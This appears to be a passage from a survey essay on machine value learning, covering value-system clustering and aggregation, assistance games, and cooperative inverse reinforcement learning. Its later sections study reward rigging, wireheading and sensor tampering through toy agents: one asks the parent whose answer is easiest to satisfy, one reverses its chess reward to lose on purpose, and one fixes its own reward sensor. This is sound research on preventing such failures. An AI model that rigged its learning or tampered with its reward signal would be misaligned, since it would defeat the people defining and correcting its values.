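| Car, Mu, Luan and Jia | 0.890 | 5 to 9 | 1.78 |
| Car, fixed data | 0.771 | 1 to 5 | 18.56 |

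Here the researchers measure representativeness on comparisons held out from the fixed dataset. They evaluate the policies by maximum utility loss, which is the most utility an agent could lose, whatever its weights, by having to choose from the clusters' policies instead of the best ones known.

In Firefighters, the fixed-data method reproduced 91.5% of the agents' preferences, but its policies were useless. Their loss of 46.65 over at most 50 steps is close to what a firefighter would lose by doing something pointless at every step. Reproducing preferences accurately is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to maximise.

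In Firefighters, only 47% of the new method's cluster policies were exactly Pareto-optimal under the true rewards, although the rest were close. Sometimes two clusters had different value systems but the same policy. In the car environment, the method of Mu, Luan and Jia covered the range of possible trade-offs slightly better than the new method, as measured by hypervolume.

In the car environment, comfort was the hardest value to learn. Its coherence was 0.748, compared with more than 0.88 for achievement and for safety, though the comparison methods scored only 0.649 and 0.628 on comfort. Comfort may be harder to learn because many trajectories cross no bumps and so tie on comfort, while a network that outputs decimals almost never produces an exact tie. The model's comfort rankings disagree with a quarter of the agents' judgements, so a cluster's weight on "comfort" is partly a weight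 on something other than comfort.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that their questions are easier to answer than those of Mu, Luan and Jia, because each agent answers only for itself. But in Firefighters, the learner asked each of 11 agents about 300 pairs of trajectories every 500 steps for 200,000 steps, a total of 1.32 million comparisons with three answers each. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would need far fewer comparisons.

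### Merging everyone into one value system

A simpler approach is to combine everyone's weights into one set. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights of people with a stake in how hospitals allocate donor hearts. When each person's utility is a weighted sum, the option that scores highest under the average weights also has the highest average utility. Before averaging, the paper rescales each person's weights to the same length so that nobody counts for more by using larger numbers.

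In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) define a family of averages, each the consensus closest to everyone's weights or rankings. A parameter p sets how much large disagreements count. With p = 1, the consensus minimises the total distance to all members, and they call this utilitarian. With p = 2, it is the ordinary average. With p = ∞, it minimises the distance to the furthest member, and they call this egalitarian.

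The choice of p can decide the outcome. Suppose five drivers must share a car, and their weights on efficiency are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Parameter | Consensus weight on efficiency | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.9 (the median) | City |
| p = 2 | 0.72 (the mean) | Ring road |
| p = ∞ | 0.5 (halfway between the extremes) | Motorway |

The egalitarian consensus selects the motorway, which four of the five drivers rank last. The utilitarian consensus selects the city route, even though the ring road has the highest average utility. These choices arise because the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues minimises distances between weights rather than maximising the drivers' utility.

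Merging loses the differences between people. The ring road is a reasonable compromise, but the consensus weight of 0.72 does not describe any of the five drivers. Clustering keeps the differences but does not produce a single decision. A route planner can serve each cluster separately, but a town that has to pick one energy policy would still need a way to choose between its clusters, for instance by counting their members or by protecting the smallest.

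In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) have each person state a value system and how far they are willing to move from it. People whose value systems are close enough negotiate a common one, and the link between two people breaks when an agreement would take someone past their limit. This produces several agreements, and a person who will not move far can end up alone.

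They applied this to 876 residents of a Dutch municipality who had evaluated six energy policies. The tightest limits produced 45 groups, many with a single member, and progressively looser limits produced eight, three and one. With eight groups, making the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country ranked first for one group and last for another. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that individuals were better off than under the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. But they measure how well off a person is by how close an agreement is to that person's own value system, and smaller groups of similar people will nearly always do better by that measure.

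### Disagreement about meanings

The social grounding is the most questionable part of the clustering approach. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that it may fail in multicultural societies, and it can fail even among users of one app, as it did when the two uHelp communities understood "fairness" differently. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of respect at a funeral, which calls for black clothes in Western cultures and white ones in many Asian cultures. In their data from the European Values Study, a large survey, religious people in Denmark gave divorce an average score of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, while religious people in Georgia gave it −0.50. The paper uses these scores to measure what "religiosity" means in each country, although they arguably measure what religious people approve of rather than what religiosity means.

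When people disagree about what a value means, a common grounding can make them seem to disagree about how important it is. Suppose Farid and Greta both weight efficiency and sustainability equally. Farid thinks sustainability means using little fuel, while Greta thinks it means protecting the countryside, and the motorway cuts through a forest.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability (Farid) | Sustainability (Greta) | Farid's total | Greta's total |
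|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −1.90 | −1.50 |
| Ring road | −1.9 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.70 | −1.70 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −1.65 | −2.05 |

Greta prefers the city route to the ring road and the ring road to the motorway. If the social grounding defines sustainability as low fuel use, the learner can reproduce her ranking perfectly, but only with a weight on efficiency above 0.83. The learner would then put her in a cluster of people in a hurry and conclude that she hardly cares about sustainability. Her choices would not reveal the mistake, unlike Dora's, which no weights could reproduce.

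The mistake would matter if the options changed. Suppose a new road through the forest takes 1.5 hours and uses 1.8 units of fuel. With a weight of 0.9 on efficiency, the model scores the new road at −1.53 and the city route at −1.82, so it would send Greta through the forest. But if she scores the new road at −2.6 for sustainability, her own total is −2.05 for that road and −1.50 for the city route, so she would prefer the city route.

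The learner could discover the problem by asking her which routes are more sustainable, since her answers would lower the coherence of the fuel-based grounding. But coherence is an average, so if one driver in ten reversed every judgement about sustainability, coherence for that value would still be 0.9, which is higher than the new algorithm achieved for any value in the car environment. The simulated agents there all had the same true grounding, so the shortfall was entirely learning error. With real people, a designer who saw 0.88 could not tell whether the learner had made mistakes or a minority meant something else. Measuring coherence separately for each person would be more informative.

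Maximising coherence also settles such disagreements by majority. If nine drivers take a value to mean fuel and one takes it to mean countryside, the most coherent grounding follows the nine wherever they differ. The clusters can then represent the tenth driver only through her weights.

Averaging the meanings is no better. Suppose half of a group scores wearing black to a funeral at 0.8 for respect and wearing white at −0.8, and the other half does the opposite. Both averages are 0, so in the consensus the colour of clothes is irrelevant to respect, even though everyone in the group thinks it matters.

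The approach of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues handles this case better, because people must be close in both meanings and weights to reach an agreement. In their example of four friends choosing how to travel, one gives private cars the top score for tradition, while another is used to carpooling and considers car sharing more traditional. The method can put these two in different groups. On the European data, it split the countries into two groups, whose agreed scores for divorce among religious people were −0.37 and 0.23. The paper lists the more favourable scores under the more religious group of countries, which conflicts with the data for individual countries, so the labels were probably swapped. However, once groups have different groundings, it is no longer clear what it means to say that one cares more about religiosity than the other.

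Splitting the label into "low fuel use" and "unspoilt countryside" avoids this difficulty, as splitting "fairness" did. But the designer has to find out what people mean before choosing the labels. The Swiss train data could not have helped with that, because nobody had asked the passengers what they meant by comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave groundings that vary between agents to future work.

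## Agents that act while they are still learning what to value

In most of the models so far, a learner first estimates people's values and an agent then acts on the estimate. An agent that works with the same people for years learns and acts at the same time. Its actions partly determine what evidence it sees, so it has to decide when a question is worth asking, and it may be able to influence the answer.

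### A probability for each utility function

The value learner that Dewey defines in *Learning What to Value* does not commit itself to one utility function. It keeps a set of candidates and picks the action with the highest expected utility over all of them:

best action = argmax_a Σ_h P(h | h_now, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

- h_now is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and a is an action it could take next.
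- h is a complete history that could follow, and P(h | h_now, a) is its probability, given how the agent would act later.
- U is a candidate utility function, and U(h) is the number it gives to the history h.
- P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything in h.

Suppose a car picks up a passenger who either is in a hurry (probability 0.6) or wants to save fuel (0.4). The car can choose a route immediately or ask her first. Asking lowers utility by 1 because it interrupts her.

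| Plan | Utility if she is in a hurry | Utility if she wants to save fuel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| City route | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Motorway | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Ask, then take the route she needs | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Asking has the highest expected utility, although nobody programmed the car to be curious. If the car were already 95% sure that she was in a hurry, the city route would have an expected utility of 9.6 and asking would not be worthwhile. Asking is the best plan whenever the probability that she is in a hurry is between about 0.17 and 0.875.

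The result depends on P(U | h), which uses the beliefs the car will have at the end of the history. If the car instead scored every plan with its present beliefs, it would never ask. After asking, it would take the city route 60% of the time and the motorway 40% of the time, so it would score asking at 0.6 × 6.8 + 0.4 × 6.4 − 1 = 5.64, which is less than the 6.8 for taking the city route without asking. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about a drone that delivers sandwiches. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) adds that an agent which always pursued its current mixture of utility functions would have a reason to stop its later self from learning, and might even remove its own ability to learn.

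The formula also requires all the candidate utility functions to be on one scale. Multiplying the fuel-saver's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but raises the motorway's expected utility to 42.4 and the city route's only to 14, so a car that could not ask would switch to the motorway. The designer has to choose the scale as well as P(U | h).

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

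*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the human a second player, whereas Dewey's agent treats people as part of its surroundings. The paper addresses two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, the robot takes on the person's goals as its own, so a robot that infers from someone's mornings that she wants coffee would start wanting coffee itself instead of bringing her some. Second, the robot learns by watching the person do the task efficiently, which teaches it poorly because she never shows it things like where the spare coffee supplies are.

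Their game consists of:

- a set S of states, and sets of actions A_H for the human and A_R for the robot;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R);
- a set Θ of reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one, and only the human observes it;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- a starting distribution P_0 over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ.

Both players see the state and each other's actions. Their shared reward is enough to give the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

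Planning for two players with private information is extremely hard in general, but here θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see and gives the human a rule such as "if θ is this, do that". The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent cannot see part of the state. This POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so a version of Firefighters with 400 states and six possible sets of weights would have 2,400. Because the problem reduces to a POMDP of this form, the robot can choose its actions using only the current state and its belief about θ, without keeping the history.

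The reduced problem can still be very large. With five actions and six possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 5^6 = 15,625 rules at each step for the human alone. The solution also assumes that the two players can agree on a joint plan before the human learns θ, which the researchers call clearly infeasible in reality.

### Why a teacher departs from expert behaviour

The following example shows why the human should not simply do her best work while the robot watches. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

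Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. The robot expects her to make two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if she is indifferent.

| Human makes | Her reward | Robot's conclusion | Robot makes | Robot's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

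She gives up 0.02 in her own round to gain 4.1 in the robot's. The same choice is worthwhile whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that believed it was watching an expert would be slightly wrong about θ in nearly all of these cases, but it would still make the right supplies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions for each setting. The robot used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, while in one example the teaching demonstrator visited both good areas. The robot did better on every measure when it learned from the teaching demonstrator. Teaching worked best when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour, because a robot that expected perfect behaviour could not distinguish between rewards that had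 the same best path. The demonstrators were algorithms designed with knowledge of how the robot learned, which real users usually lack.

An active agent can also create informative situations. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) shows that an agent can learn a shared reward efficiently when its own policies strongly affect what happens after its partner acts. Changing its policy then works like moving the partner to a new environment, which is one way to reduce ambiguity about the reward behind the partner's behaviour.

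### Solving larger games

Until recently, researchers had solved these games, now usually called assistance games, only for small grids with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human player and an assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. Each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, both earn a point, and each mistake loses them a point.

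A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible plans. Working with a simulated human, it built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

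The assistant also needs a realistic model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models based on nearly optimal planning predicted real players badly, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning worked best. Participants rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the remaining wrong ones.

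Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of the game. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action before responding. Even with just ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. Over many rounds, their algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best pair. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

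Reducing the shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. However, the human has to follow a learning algorithm too. Her preferences may change between rounds, but their sequence is fixed in advance, so the assistant cannot influence them.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns the car's calculation into a practical method for language-model assistants. The assistant lists several guesses about what the user wants, weights them, and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a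 fifth as many questions.

The method also accounts for corrections. Suppose the passenger could redirect the car at the first junction, which would reduce utility by 1. Setting off on the city route would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, which is higher than that of asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their assistant often chose to act rather than ask when corrections reduced utility only slightly.

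Whether a person can correct a robot also depends on how the robot interprets her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example with toy blocks in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the wide shape, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to that goal.

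She puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is an expert working alone infers that she would certainly do this if she wanted the wide shape, and would do it half the time if she wanted the tall one. Its probability for the wide shape rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so it puts its block on top and builds the tall shape. It would also have built the tall shape if she had put her block on top, so she has no way to get the wide one. A robot that expects her to teach infers that she would have built upwards to signal the tall shape, so it correctly adds its block at the side.

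Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning solves every game in which each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. But the human may not be teaching. If she acts like an expert working alone, the robot that expects teaching builds the wrong shape in half of the cases where she wants the tall one, or 40% of all cases. The robot that does not expect teaching is wrong only in the 20% of cases where she wants the wide one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human* (2019) proves more generally that pairing a robot that takes behaviour literally with a human who teaches works better than pairing a robot that expects teaching with a human who does not teach.

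*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) extends learning through interaction to settings where the learner and the expert may partly compete. The learner's total reward came within 5% of that of agents that knew the true rewards.

### Steering the evidence

In an assistance game, the assistant cannot change the true goal, θ. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on θ rather than on the human's approval. Other learning schemes in effect define the right reward as whatever a person ends up saying, which an agent may be able to influence.

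Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The banker's reward function, R_B, is easy to satisfy and yields 10. The doctor's, R_D, yields 1. A learning process is a rule P(R | h) that gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h. The agent maximises the expected reward under whichever function it ends up with, as in Dewey's formula. Two definitions follow, in which μ stands for a possible environment:

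- A process is uninfluenceable if P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h). The environment settles how likely each reward function is to be right, and the history only provides information about the environment.
- A process is unriggable if the expected reward function, Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R, is the same for every policy π, and stays independent of the policy as the history unfolds. Otherwise it is riggable.

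The child's rule can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the parents would say:

| Parents' answers | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same, either career equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent, either career equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

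When the parents' answers are independent, the child cannot favour banking by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents happen to disagree, the "right" career still depends on which parent the child asks, so it isn't a fact about the environment.

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother because her answer leads to the easier reward. Suppose asking her also reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because that gives a total of 9 and asking the father gives only 1. Yet asking the father gives more reward under either function: 10 rather than 9 under the banker function, and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty". They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it. For every riggable process, the best policy does it under some relabelling of the reward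 functions.

They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds in expectation if the set of environments is large enough. The converse is less reassuring than it sounds, because they have to reinterpret the true reward to make the child's independent case uninfluenceable. The reinterpretation doesn't change the child's behaviour, but if both parents would say "banker", the true reward becomes 1.5 × R_B − 0.5 × R_D, which penalises success as a doctor.

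An unriggable process can therefore still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. Whether or not it does, it has an even chance of ending up with the reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

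Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. An agent that must satisfy whatever a person will write in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself. If it must instead satisfy what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. They tested a version of this in a small grid, where the right reward is whatever the mother would have said. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step, and the father is closer than the mother.

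| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

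In the second row, the agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor". But its rule keeps both careers equally likely until it asks, so it avoids the question and counts half the money as reward.

Under this remedy, the designer has to decide in advance whose answer would have counted. The researchers acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. A designer who wants to be able to correct the agent's values may therefore have to accept some risk of rigging.

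Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning meets the stricter definition if the robot updates its belief about θ with the same model of the human that it uses to plan. Its belief can still be false if that model is wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone cannot confirm the model.

### Rewards as evidence about values

Ordinary reinforcement learning has an extreme form of this problem. A capable agent that maximises the reward it observes may tamper with its own sensor, which researchers call wireheading. Everitt and Hutter have the agent treat the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function u. If it observes reward r in state s, it discards every candidate for which u(s) differs from r and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

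This does not stop the tampering by itself. Suppose a chess agent considers two utility functions, of which the first is the true one:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. Only u2 is compatible with a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent becomes certain of u2 and scores the plan at 1. A neutral position scores 0, so the agent prefers to lose.

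Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two probabilities. B(r | s) is the agent's prediction that its sensor will show r in state s. C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give s the value r. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree for every reward in every state that could result. Losing with a sensor fixed at 1 fails the test, because B(1 | s) = 1 but C(1 | s) = 1/3. Losing with a working sensor passes, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

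They prove that for every permitted action, the value reduces to:

V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) × Σ_u C(u) × u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in the expression the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The proof uses a version of "conservation of expected ethics", a principle from Armstrong's 2015 paper. Under this principle, an action should, on average, leave the agent's beliefs about the right utility function unchanged.

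An agent's beliefs can stay the same on average even when every piece of evidence is misleading. If u1 and u2 were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. This resembles the reversed chess reward. Everitt and Hutter reply that an agent has no incentive to install such a sensor and that tampering rarely happens by accident.

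The theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, so the agent never uses what it learns, and the model cannot represent the car's decision to ask. The designer also has to make B and C agree whenever the sensor works. In a toy experiment with 20 states and ten utility functions, knowing that the sensor worked in two states was enough to derive C from B. The reward maximiser always tampered with the sensor, while the constrained agent chose only from actions that passed the test, and under most settings those actions left the sensor alone.

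### Uncertainty about meanings as well as weights

In these models, a hypothesis is generally a complete utility function or goal. Dewey's agent could become certain that a passenger prefers the city route without representing whether she cares about time, scenery or noise, so Sotala's complaint that preferences are black boxes also applies here. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* suggests inferring some of a person's values from the person's other values, which requires hypotheses with more internal structure.

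The office-supplies game has a little of this structure. Its θ is a weight, and the numbers of paperclips and staples act as a fixed grounding. A designer who knew the grounding of efficiency and sustainability could let θ be a driver's value weights and use the same theory. A designer who was also uncertain about the grounding would need a joint prior over groundings and weights.

Consider Greta again, for whom sustainability means unspoilt countryside. A car that does not know this might start with four equally likely hypotheses:

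| Meaning of sustainability | Weight on efficiency | City | Motorway | New forest road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fuel use | 0.5 | −1.90 | −1.65 | −1.65 |
| Low fuel use | 0.9 | −1.82 | −2.01 | −1.53 |
| Unspoilt countryside | 0.5 | −1.50 | −2.05 | −2.05 |
| Unspoilt countryside | 0.9 | −1.74 | −2.09 | −1.61 |

If she always takes her best route, choosing the city route over the motorway rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. On average the city route scores −1.69 and the forest road −1.73, so the car narrowly avoids the forest, whereas the learner that treated sustainability as low fuel use sent her through it.

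The car could also ask whether she prefers the forest road to the city route, which would raise the expected score by 0.14. Asking which of the two original routes is more sustainable would raise it by only 0.10. But if she answered that she preferred the forest road, both meanings would remain equally likely, so the question about meaning could be more useful over many trips.

Such a model needs to account for each kind of evidence separately, because judgements about sustainability depend only on the grounding, while choices also depend on the weights. The car also has to track the grounding and weights jointly. After Greta's choice, for example, a weight of 0.9 is certain if she means fuel but has probability 1/2 if she means countryside. For a group with a social grounding, the car would use everyone's judgements to update one shared belief about meanings and would keep a separate belief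 about each person's weights.

The prior must also fix the units of each value's scores, because averaging across groundings raises the same difficulty as averaging across utility functions. The table assumes that one point of lost countryside is as bad as one point of wasted fuel, but we cannot confirm this from Greta's choices.

None of the models described here has such a prior. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fit one grounding and one set of weights for each agent or cluster, and assign no probabilities to the alternatives. In the assistance games, the priors are over rewards, goals or intents. In some versions of their method, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues split a user's intent into components, but they update the components independently, which would lose the link between Greta's meaning and her weights.

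An agent with such a prior could also manipulate what it learned about what words mean. If the car could choose which passenger to ask about "sustainability", and adopted that person's answer for everyone, it would do best to ask the passenger whose definition was easiest to satisfy. To prevent this, the designer would have to decide beforehand whose understanding of the word counts.
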